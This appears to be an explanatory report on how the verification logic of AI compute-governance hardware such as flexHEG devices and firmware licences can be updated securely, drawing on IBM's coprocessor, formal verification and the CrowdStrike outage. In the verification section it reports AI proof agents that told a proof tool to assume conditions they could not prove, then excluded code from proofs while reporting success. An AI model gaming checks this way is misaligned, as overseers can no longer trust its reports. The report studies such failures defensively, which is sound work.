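# Updating the Verification Logic of Deployed AI Safety Hardware

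## What is being updated, and why not leave it fixed?

AI safety hardware is a device inside or beside an AI accelerator that checks what the accelerator is doing and, in some designs, stops it from breaking a rule. An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Governments are interested in these chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, export controls can restrict who gets advanced chips, and the number of operations a chip performs can be measured and roughly indicates what the resulting model can do.

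An AI safety device contains a program, a ruleset that states what is allowed, and parameters such as limits and dates. Together these form its verification logic, which determines whether a use complies. Someone will want to change this logic after thousands of devices have left the factory, and whoever can change it can also disable it or use it for other purposes.

### Two designs

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the more ambitious design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA. A flexHEG puts an accelerator and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside one sealed enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt and sign what leaves. If someone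 tampers with the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key the device uses to sign its claims. An optional setting also blows microscopic fuses in the accelerator, leaving it useless. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A flexHEG's basic function is to produce claims that a suspicious party can believe. Suppose a state has promised not to train any model with more than a given number of operations. Each guarantee processor tracks the work of its own accelerator and exchanges authenticated messages with the others. Together, the processors can then support the claim that the training took fewer than X operations, without revealing the exact number or the model.

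Enforcement is optional. With a ruleset loaded, the guarantee processor can block work outside a permitted location or without a valid licence, or halt training when a model scores above a set limit on a capability test. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the ruleset, which could be the chip's owner alone, a quorum of states, or some group in between. The devices might need new firmware about every three months to keep working.

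A firmware-based licence demands far less of the hardware, since it needs no second processor and does not analyse the workload. An authority signs a short file that permits a particular chip to work for a set period or perform a set amount of computation. The owner copies the file onto the machine, which needs no network connection, and the chip's firmware checks the signature and stops work once the permission runs out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found offline licensing of this sort in three of the eight proposals for international AI agreements it compared. The licence's verification logic is small, but it includes code that reads files from outside, and a flaw in that code would matter as much as a flaw in a flexHEG.

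### Some terms from computer security

Most updates to safety hardware would change its firmware or the data that the firmware reads. Firmware is the software that a device keeps in its own permanent memory and runs beneath all its other software, starting when the device powers on.

A hash is a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing a single character in the file gives an entirely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A computer can therefore check whether two programs are identical by comparing their hashes.

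A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer applies a private key, which stays secret, to the hash of a file, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. This check cannot show that the file is free of errors or that it is the latest version.

Secure boot checks signatures at start-up so that only firmware signed with an accepted key can run. A small piece of unchangeable code checks the first stage of the firmware before running it, the first stage checks the next, and so on.

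The trusted component, which security engineers call the trusted computing base, is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It is called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. In a flexHEG, the trusted component includes the guarantee processor, its firmware and the enclosure. Each feature added to the firmware gives auditors more to read and more chances to miss a flaw.

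Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which firmware and rules it is running. The device hashes its firmware and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. A remote party then compares the hash with that of a firmware version it has examined. A flexHEG wipes its key when someone opens the enclosure so that the device can no longer produce valid attestations.

### What exists in late 2026

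FlexHEG remains a proposal. In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms and classed on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible on paper but has no working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. Little seems to have changed by December, when David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, judged the technical tools for verifying a treaty unready for deployment in a blog survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*.

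Updating depends on problems that researchers have not yet solved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists among them anti-tamper hardware, enforcing limits on computing, and verifying where a chip is. An update check protects little if the owner can open the device and bypass it.

Location checks are nevertheless the closest to deployment. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI accelerators, announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips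 worldwide in a count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a chip's location from server telemetry and communication delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip's reply arrives within one millisecond of a request, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Nvidia describes the tool as gathering evidence for auditors, so it belongs with the devices that check rather than those that enforce.

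A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make a check of this kind compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a firm can prepare for periodic inspections and that a year is too long to wait.

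The bill also requires the department to rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, this limits the first mandatory mechanisms to what engineers could do on that date. Anything better would have to reach those chips later as an update, or wait for new chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) brought the report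 to a wider audience. The announcement about Fleet Intelligence came less than three weeks later. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes it as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The bill has its best chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. In July its backers moved to attach three export-control measures to the defence bill, a move Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included provisions to further restrict China's access to AI chips. None of it was law at that point, but the House could vote that same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China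 chip restrictions*).

### An invented example and three kinds of change

No enforcing device has been deployed yet, so the example here is hypothetical. The device sits beside each accelerator in a large data centre and halts any training run that passes 10^26 operations. Seven parties, called approvers, can sign an update, and at least five must provide valid signatures to authorise it. Each installed version expires after 90 days unless the approvers renew it.

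An accelerator that sustains 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the rule's limit alone, but about 12,900 of them together would reach it in 90 days. To apply the rule, a device therefore has to combine its count with those of thousands of others, and they must all run compatible versions of the counting code. The version in use when a long training run begins can be replaced before the run ends.

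People may want to change this device for different reasons. One is to repair a security flaw. For example, the code that reads messages from neighbouring devices might mishandle an overlong message in a way that an attacker could exploit to take control. The repaired device counts the same operations and halts the same runs as before. Repairs need to be installed quickly, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was, which makes devices still on the old version easier targets.

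A change to the rule-checking program alters how the device uses evidence to reach a decision. As new accelerators support new number formats and developers spread training over several sites, a counting method that suited last year's workloads starts to undercount. The way to tell training apart from other work also changes. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but in cooperative cloud environments; nobody has systematically tested them on disguised workloads. A program that relies on such classifiers will need revision as architectures and disguises change.

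Changes to rules or parameters alter what is allowed. The approvers might cut the limit from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, or require a safety evaluation partway through any large run. Cutting the limit changes one number and no code. Requiring an evaluation might also involve new code if the original program can't run one.

These categories overlap in ways that a dishonest or careless author could exploit. For instance, an update to the example device could make it count each low-precision operation as half an operation. The limit in the ruleset would still be 10^26, but a developer training in low precision could do twice as many operations before the device halted the run. A reviewer who compared only the old and new rulesets would find no difference.

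### The case for a device that never changes

The obvious way to avoid these difficulties is to forbid change. If the factory fixes the logic in silicon, the device has no update channel to hijack and no approvers to bribe. Auditors need to examine the design only once, because their findings hold for every faithful copy for as long as the chips last. Permanence also has diplomatic value, since a commitment should reassure a rival more if nobody can quietly revise it.

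Ansari describes a design by Petrie that comes close to this ideal. It scatters thousands of licence-checking blocks across the accelerator, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each able to cut off circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand such blocks would add less than one per cent to the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The public keys sit in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets permanently. The blocks do one small task and might never need to do anything else. But whoever issues the licences would still have the power to change what the chip may do.

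Fixed logic becomes a liability when it does anything more elaborate than a licence check, first because rules go out of date. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One group of researchers has already recommended raising that threshold to 10^26. According to figures that Ansari cites, the computation used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. If that pace held for the four years that wide deployment might take, the largest runs would grow 256-fold, while a threshold fixed in silicon would stay the same.

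The limit may also need to be tightened. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on the possibility that dangerous capabilities will need less computation over time, which would make a limit that was strict enough at the start too loose. Nobody can choose a fixed limit today that is sure to become neither too strict nor too loose.

Legal rules can be revoked entirely. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, imposed reporting requirements on operators of computing clusters that had fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Chips with those thresholds built in would have kept applying a rule that no longer existed.

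The other reason to update the logic is to fix flaws. Petrie and colleagues propose regular firmware updates, partly to change the ruleset and partly to keep every device's security current. An audit before release can catch many mistakes in a program but cannot guarantee catching them all, and the owner of the machine containing the safety hardware may have a strong motive to look for any that remain.

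Early devices will probably need repair the most. Petrie and colleagues expect that first versions may have to compromise on both security and the sophistication of the rules they support. If the logic cannot change, the only way to fix a bad version is to replace the chips. Wide deployment is estimated to take four years, so the bad version could remain in use for roughly that long.

### Who might interfere with an update

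Phones and servers receive updates all the time, and much of the engineering also applies to AI safety hardware. A phone's owner normally wants flaws fixed, and the owner and the manufacturer want to keep out the same attackers. The owner of safety hardware, however, may be better off if a flaw stays unfixed.

Suppose the owner of the example data centre is 40 days from finishing a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations when the approvers cut the limit to 5 × 10^25. Installing the update would end the run. The owner controls the building, the power and the network cable, so they could leave the update uninstalled, or install it and later try to restore the older version. The 90-day lifetime limits the delay, but the run will still finish if the current version has more than 40 days left. An owner with more at stake could attack the device physically, with years to work on it and spare units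 to practise on.

Researchers disagree about how much the device must resist such an owner. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that can withstand attacks by a state. Ansari thinks that is the wrong standard and argues for tamper-evident hardware, modeled on international nuclear inspections, where the aim is for interference to leave traces an inspector can find. On Ansari's view, an update scheme can rely on inspectors to catch an owner who bypasses it. If there are no inspectors, the enclosure alone has to prevent the bypass.

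The update channel is an attractive target for outsiders with no legitimate role in the system, such as criminal groups or foreign intelligence services. All traffic to and from the accelerator passes through a flexHEG's guarantee processor, so an attacker who got the processor to accept malicious firmware might copy a valuable model or shut down a competitor's data centre.

An insider at the chip maker, the firmware developers or an organisation that holds a signing key can plant a flaw before anyone signs the code, or misuse the key itself. In both cases the resulting update has a valid signature, so cryptographic checks on the device will not stop it. Any defence has to come earlier, from the people who review and sign updates.

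Approvers, which may be governments or companies that answer to them, may also use their legitimate power over the device for purposes the owner never accepted. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware mechanisms meant to reveal how the largest developers use their chips could also serve to surveil individuals who use such hardware for legitimate purposes. An update could add surveillance to a device that left the factory without it. The approvers' power also raises fears of a hidden off-switch. Petrie and colleagues offer flexHEG as a substitute for the neutral third party that rival states cannot find, but if one side controls the updates, the other must again trust its rival.

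Protecting against one of these parties often gives another more power. If the example device had to install every properly signed update immediately, its owner could not refuse a stricter limit, but any five approvers acting together could halt the data centre. If the owner had a right to decline updates, that danger would be smaller, but the owner could leave a known flaw in place for as long as it was useful to them.

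## Which parts of the device should never change?

Even if a safety device has to accept updates, engineers can build part of it permanently into silicon. That part should be small enough to check thoroughly, and it should do a job that new rules and AI methods will not affect.

### From fixed to changeable

The example device has five layers, each relying on those beneath it. Start-up code in read-only memory runs first whenever the device powers on. It starts the update verifier, the code that accepts or rejects updates. Above the verifier are the rule-checking program, the ruleset and the parameters.

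| Layer | What a flaw could cost | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | An attacker controls everything that runs afterwards | Nobody, short of replacing the chip |
| Update verifier | The device accepts forged updates or rejects genuine ones | Whoever controls the verifier, if it is rewritable; otherwise nobody |
| Rule-checking program | The device miscounts, or a malformed message lets an attacker take it over | The firmware developers, with the approvers' signatures |
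| Ruleset | The device permits a forbidden use or blocks a lawful one | The approvers, without new code if the program can already apply the new rule |
| Parameters | One limit or date is wrong | The approvers, by sending a new value |

Flaws do more damage in the lower layers. A wrong limit distorts one rule until the approvers correct it, but a verifier that accepts forged updates lets an attacker replace every layer above it. Lower layers also need to change less often. Approvers might revise the parameters several times a year, while the start-up code has no reason to change when the rules do. The update verifier is the hard case, because a flaw there would do nearly as much damage as one in the start-up code, but its cryptography is complicated and goes out of date.

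### How IBM's coprocessor replaced its own code

IBM's engineers faced this problem in the 1990s when they designed a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a sealed package that erases its secrets when someone breaks in, so that it can run programs reliably even in an adversary's hands. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes the device, which IBM began selling in August 1997 as a plug-in card for ordinary computers. One possible use was electronic cash, where the person holding the card would profit from altering the balance. The designers could not count on a trusted technician visiting the card after it left the factory, so they had to be able to repair it by sending files over a public network.

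The card's software has four layers. Miniboot 0 is in read-only memory and never changes. Miniboot 1, in rewritable memory, checks signatures and installs updates, including updates to itself. The third layer is an operating system, and the fourth is an application. Smith and Weingart put the signature check in a rewritable layer because public-key cryptography was too complex, and changed too often, to put in read-only memory.

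Different organisations can control the layers without trusting one another. The authority over Miniboot appoints the authorities over operating systems, which appoint the authorities over applications. Ordinarily, a layer's authority replaces it by signing a package that contains the new code, a public key for checking the next update, and a description of the devices the package is for. Miniboot 1 checks the signature against the public key already stored in that layer. The description can also set conditions. For instance, if version 2 of an operating system has a security hole, an application's authority can make its program load only on cards with version 3 or later.

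Replacing a lower layer endangers the secrets above it, since a new operating system could read everything the application has stored. When an authority loads its code, it therefore sets a rule for future changes to each rewritable layer underneath: accept them always, never, or only with its countersignature. If a new operating system breaks the application's rule, the card still installs it but erases the application's secrets in the same indivisible step. The card will not run the application again until someone with the proper authority reloads it.

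Ordinary loading fails when a layer is empty or damaged, because the key for checking the signature is stored in that layer. In an emergency load, the authority one layer down vouches for the public key of the authority above, and the card checks the package against that key. A dishonest operating-system authority could use this to install its own application. To make that pointless, an emergency load erases the secrets of the layer it replaces and of every layer above.

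Miniboot 0 can also reload a broken Miniboot 1. Miniboot 0 is read-only and has no public-key cryptography, so it relies on secret keys that the card generated at the factory and shares with the authority over Miniboot 0. This repair erases the card's signing key, so the authority must certify the card again before the card can prove it is genuine.

The designers assumed that any rewritable software might behave arbitrarily badly, so they put a separate circuit in control of access to memory. The circuit holds a number that starts at zero, and each layer of software raises it before handing control to the next. Once Miniboot has finished, the circuit blocks all writing to the stored code and all reading of Miniboot's keys, whatever the operating system does. Only a reset can lower the number, and every reset returns it to zero and restarts the card in Miniboot 0.

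Safety hardware could reuse most of this design, but erasing secrets would have a different effect. Erasure on IBM's card protects the party whose secrets it holds. The data stored on the example device includes a count of its operations so far, which is evidence about the owner that the owner might want erased. An owner who could repeat an emergency load at will could keep resetting the count. To prevent this, the device would have to store the count where emergency loading cannot erase it, or report it to other devices before the load.

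### Stating the guarantees formally

Smith and Austel (1998), in *Trusting Trusted Hardware*, tried to define the card's guarantees precisely enough for a computer to check. They numbered the layers from 0 (Miniboot 0) to 3 (the application) and described the card by the contents, owner and condition of each layer. Two of their five goals concerned who can change the software.

One of these goals is called control of software. Suppose layer N of an untampered card changes other than by losing status (for example, by becoming unreliable after a memory fault). Then a command must have caused a change, and the first such command must have required a secret belonging to one of the authorities that controlled layers 0 to N at the start.

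The other is recoverability. If layers 0 to N − 1 work, the authorities over them can issue commands that put any chosen contents in layer N, leave the lower layers unchanged, and confirm that the repair took place. This holds whatever layer N contains, including malicious code.

Control of software and recoverability are separate goals, and neither implies the other. A device whose software can never change meets the first goal but cannot recover from a flaw. If the owner of any layer may rewrite layer N, the device is recoverable, but its authorities have lost control of it. The remaining goals are that only trusted code can reach a layer's secrets, that outsiders can tell genuine software from an impostor, and that an interruption at any moment leaves the other guarantees intact.

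Smith and Austel also considered what would fail if they removed parts of the design. Without the locks on stored code, nobody could be sure which program was carrying out the updates. If every update erased all secrets, a card could not prove afterwards that it was the same untampered card.

By 1999 the team had checked its model with a theorem prover. The model covered interrupted commands but was too abstract to cover badly formatted ones, so the team looked for problems with those by analysing the code separately. Leaving badly formatted input out of the model is a serious gap for an update verifier, which has to read files from people who may want to break it.

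### Fixing the verifier or leaving it open

If the update verifier cannot be changed, its flaws are permanent, and similar low-level code in AMD's processors has had flaws. Even a flawless verifier can become outdated. IBM's read-only code, for example, used DES, which the US government has since withdrawn as a standard. For the same reason, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want flexHEG updates to carry signatures that a quantum computer could not forge.

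If the verifier can be changed, a single bad update can replace it with one that accepts anything, and that update could be formally valid. Petrie and Aarne would let an approved update change who approves later ones, so five of the seven approvers in the example could vote out the other two. In Smith and Austel's analysis, any guarantee about the card's future likewise depends on Miniboot behaving correctly now, because Miniboot controls what replaces it.

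IBM compromised by making a small rescue path, Miniboot 0, permanent and leaving the everyday verifier, Miniboot 1, changeable. A malicious Miniboot 1 cannot prevent its own removal, because Miniboot 0 runs first after every reset. But the holder of the rescue keys can always take over the card. Others can detect a takeover because it destroys the card's signing key.

Two open-source designs for a chip's security block check software differently. OpenTitan, which Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched, resembles IBM's card. Its read-only code checks a second stage that the chip's maker can update, and the second stage checks the owner's software. Caliptra, a joint project of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, keeps the signature check for its own firmware in read-only memory. The vendor signs that firmware, and the owner can add a second signature. A mistake in Caliptra's check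 could require new chips, while the maker of an OpenTitan chip could patch a mistake in the second stage.

Anyone can inspect either design, which would help if rival states had to rely on the same device. Petrie and Aarne name OpenTitan as a possible starting point for the guarantee processor, which they expect to take 10 to 40 person-years to design. Much of that work would go into features that an ordinary security block lacks, such as reading an accelerator's memory and keeping months of logs.

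Even the circuits can change in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that takes on a new circuit layout when someone loads a configuration file. *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware* (Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues, 2019) describes using an FPGA to avoid relying on an outside party to keep the signing key safe. When the device first starts, in a trusted facility, it generates a key pair and signs its initial configuration with the private key. It then stores that key where only the FPGA can use it and sets secure boot to reject anything signed with another key, so even the manufacturer can no longer load a new configuration directly.

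The running configuration contains the policy for accepting updates that would replace it. If a proposed update satisfies the policy, the device itself signs the update and restarts with it. The policy might require a developer's signature, a PIN from the user, or both. It could also forbid all updates, and a configuration can make that permanent by discarding the private key.

On a safety device, the policy could require five of seven approvers, and a thief who stole a manufacturer's key would gain nothing. But each configuration brings its own policy, so one carelessly written policy can weaken the check on every later configuration. Coughlin and colleagues also leave implementation bugs out of their threat model, although they expect such bugs to exist. In their prototype, the FPGA could not write to the storage card, so during an update it had to release the private key to a small operating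 system on a neighbouring processor, and that operating system became part of the trusted component.

Some parts might stay fixed for political reasons. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal fallback ruleset that slows the accelerator but that nobody can revoke, so owners know the worst the approvers can do to them. They say a major drawback is that nobody could patch a security flaw in this ruleset without the users' cooperation.

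### How much code can anyone verify?

The case for freezing a layer is stronger if people can be confident it is correct. Smaller layers are easier to audit because auditors have to consider how each piece of code interacts with the rest, which tends to make the work grow faster than the program. Formal verification goes further than an audit. Developers specify exactly what the code should do and prove mathematically that it always does so, with a computer checking every step of the proof.

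The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. Its developers published the first proof in 2009 and reported that it covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. A proof about C code holds for the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler seL4 uses has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs. Klein (2017) describes work that extends the proof to the binary code the processor runs.

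Each proof holds only for the version it covers. On 64-bit Arm processors, seL4 needed separate proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. According to the seL4 Foundation, the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof in 2026. Another variant, MCS, required new proofs about some 500 C functions. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* says that a donor paid for the framework and that the foundation was seeking more money to finish. At that cost, nobody could prove a new version of a rule-checking program every three months.

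AI is cutting the cost quickly. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* reported that a small specialised model had proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% in earlier attempts. A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed on a representative seL4 theorem. But the conference version of the paper reported that a system combining a specially trained model with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark.

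Those experiments tested AI on theorems that people had already proved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line kernel that was not designed for verification. The project took 102 days, including building the method from scratch, and found 11 bugs in the kernel. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 for every line of the kernel, but a proof checker checks it, so nobody has to read it. The proof also covers the compiled binary, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. When the source code changed, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

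This is far less than seL4 required for a kernel of similar size, although the theorems differ. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not prove that one program cannot leak data to another, or that the system keeps making progress. A guarantee processor would need both proofs, since a leak could expose a valuable model and a freeze could halt the accelerator. People also had to plan the proof in detail, writing prompts that totaled about three times the length of the paper.

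In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify cryptography and network protocols, which are closer to what an update verifier contains. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable work by hand, though this rests on one comparison, between about six hours of supervision and six weeks of a junior developer's time. For most modules, the proofs establish only that the program never makes errors such as reading past the end of a message. Such a proof would rule out the overlong-message flaw in the example device, but it would not reveal that the device was counting low-precision operations at half their value.

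Some of Philipp's verified code was wrong. An agent swapped two fields when deriving encryption keys, and every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified their order. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent program. In another case, an agent that could not prove certain conditions told the tool to assume them and reported success. When Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. An insider could do the same deliberately, so approvers would have to run the proof checker and also examine the specification, the assumptions and the excluded code.

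If repairing a proof takes hours, the effort of verification is no longer a strong reason to freeze the rule-checking program. The read-only code should still be as small as possible, because its proof depends on a specification and a model of the hardware, and either could be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the processor they were using. They could correct the model and continue, but a chip maker that discovered such a mistake after production could not correct the read-only code.

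### Recording now and judging later

Another way to keep the device simple is to have it record what happens and let someone else apply the rules afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes such a device for the point where a data centre's network meets the outside world. The device overwrites details that could carry hidden signals, such as spare header fields and the exact timing of messages. It also hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the original data.

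The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility reruns the computation and checks it against the rules without showing the data to the inspectors. The inspectors only need to check a random sample, because if a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand.

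This device has no ruleset, so when the rules change, only the software at the facility has to change. It also needs no processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's components send, so a harmful update to one of those components should be visible. The device might still need occasional updates, for example if a new network protocol added header fields that it had to overwrite.

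Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar use for flexHEG's logs. As researchers develop better classifiers for recognising forbidden work, the new versions could find violations in old logs that earlier ones missed. An operator who fools the current classifier would therefore still risk being caught by a later one.

For this to work, the logs must contain whatever a future classifier will need. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every operation would take about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or roughly 78 gigabytes over 90 days. One device could store that much, but the combined log for 100,000 accelerators would grow by a gigabyte every second. The devices would probably have to analyse it in pieces and pass on summaries, which might omit details that would reveal a violation.

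Applying a better classifier to an old log is different from applying a stricter rule to it. An operator who used 9 × 10^25 operations when the limit was 10^26 broke no rule, even if the limit has since fallen to 5 × 10^25. The logs therefore need reliable dates, and inspectors need to keep every past ruleset.

Recording can reveal a violation without preventing it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device is meant to stop the results of secret computation from leaving the data centre, and does not directly prevent the computation itself. But they calculate that in the worst case an operator with 200,000 GPUs could hide 40 megabits a second in small variations in a model's outputs, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The model might be in use elsewhere before inspectors discovered the violation.

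Firmware-based licences could help enforce these later judgements. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's licence only after auditors had seen evidence of compliance. The code on the chip would then have the small, stable task of checking licences, while auditors applied the complicated rules. An operator who broke the rules would lose use of the chips, but only when the current licence expired.

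## Can new rules be sent as data instead of program code?

Even if AI agents can repair a proof in hours, people still have to examine the specification and assumptions behind every new version of the rule-checking program. They could skip most of that work if an update changed only the rule file. The auditors' findings about the program would remain valid, and reviewers would read a page of rules instead of thousands of lines of code. How much work this saves depends on what the rule file can express.

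### From a number to a program

The simplest rule file holds one number. The example device could store its limit of 10^26 operations in such a file, and its program could reject any value outside the range 10^25 to 10^27. A careless or corrupt update could then change the original limit by at most a factor of ten. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change within a set range might need fewer approvals than a new version of the whole system.

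A table can hold a separate value for each case that the program already distinguishes. For example, weather simulations use a lot of computation but produce no AI model. If the program can recognise them, the approvers can exempt them by setting their weight in the count to zero. But if the table also holds a weight for each number format, someone could halve the weight of low-precision operations without changing any code. The program should therefore enforce bounds on every entry.

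A restricted rule language can combine several facts in one rule. For example, a rule might exempt a weather simulation only if it uses fewer than 2,000 accelerators at a site that inspectors visited in the past year. The program still has to supply each fact. The language leaves out features such as open-ended loops, which could keep the device busy forever.

Some changes need general code. For example, approvers might want to change the counting method that Petrie and Aarne sketch for flexHEG. In this method, each device keeps a list of operation counts, one per accelerator, and attaches it to any data it sends. The receiving device keeps the higher value for each entry. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly adds up to 3,000. With only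 a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

Petrie and Aarne note that this method may miss work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning examples for training. If developers came to rely on that kind of training, the approvers might want to count those attempts, but a new limit or weight would not help if the program had never recorded them.

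| What the update contains | Cut the limit to 5 × 10^25 | Exempt weather simulations | Count discarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number within bounds | Yes | No | No |
| A table | Yes | Yes, if the program recognises them | Only if the program records them |
| Rules in a restricted language | Yes | Yes, with conditions such as size or site | Only if the program records them |
| General code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hardware can measure them |

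More expressive updates are harder to check. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule language that Amazon uses to decide who may do what in its online services, and notes that a highly expressive language may be slow to run, hard to prove safe and impossible to analyse precisely. For general code, Rice's theorem establishes that no automatic method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. FlexHEG's designers want a guarantee processor that can run general-purpose logic, so their device would have to accept the kind of update that is hardest to check.

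### The CrowdStrike failure

A fixed program still needs a part, called an interpreter, that reads each new file and acts on it. A new file can trigger a flaw in the interpreter that no earlier file reached. This happened on Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected.

The file came from the security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel and watches for signs of attack. To keep up with new attack methods without changing the kernel code, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this material as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

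In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave Falcon a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for the detection patterns, but the code that called the interpreter supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, and since a wildcard matches anything, the interpreter did not need to read the value. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) records four releases in March and April, all of which worked.

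One of the two patterns that CrowdStrike added on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. The interpreter had a list of only 20 values, so it read memory past the end of the list. Because the interpreter was running in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

Before CrowdStrike released the file, its validator compared the patterns with the definitions file, which also had 21 fields, and passed them. It did not check how many values the code supplied. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a pattern designed to match any value. CrowdStrike did not run the new patterns through the interpreter before sending them out. Falcon also goes through Microsoft's certification tests, but those use the pattern files current at the time, and CrowdStrike wrote this file five months after releasing the new feature.

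Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs to 21 and made its build tools check that number. It also prevented the interpreter from reading past the end of its list. New tests try a specific value in every field, and each new pattern now goes through its own tests and a staged release. About 99 per cent of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike had avoided program updates by sending rules as data, but repairing the interpreter required one for every Windows version of Falcon since February.

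An audit of the example device's program therefore has to cover every rule file the program could accept, including files not yet written. Any validator also has to use the same definitions as the interpreter. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not have exploited this flaw, but another interpreter might have an exploitable one. Anyone able to get a file accepted could then attack the device without changing its program.

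The designers must also decide what happens to the accelerator if the interpreter crashes. If the accelerator stops, one bad file could halt every data centre that installs it. If the accelerator keeps running, an owner could escape the rules by causing a crash.

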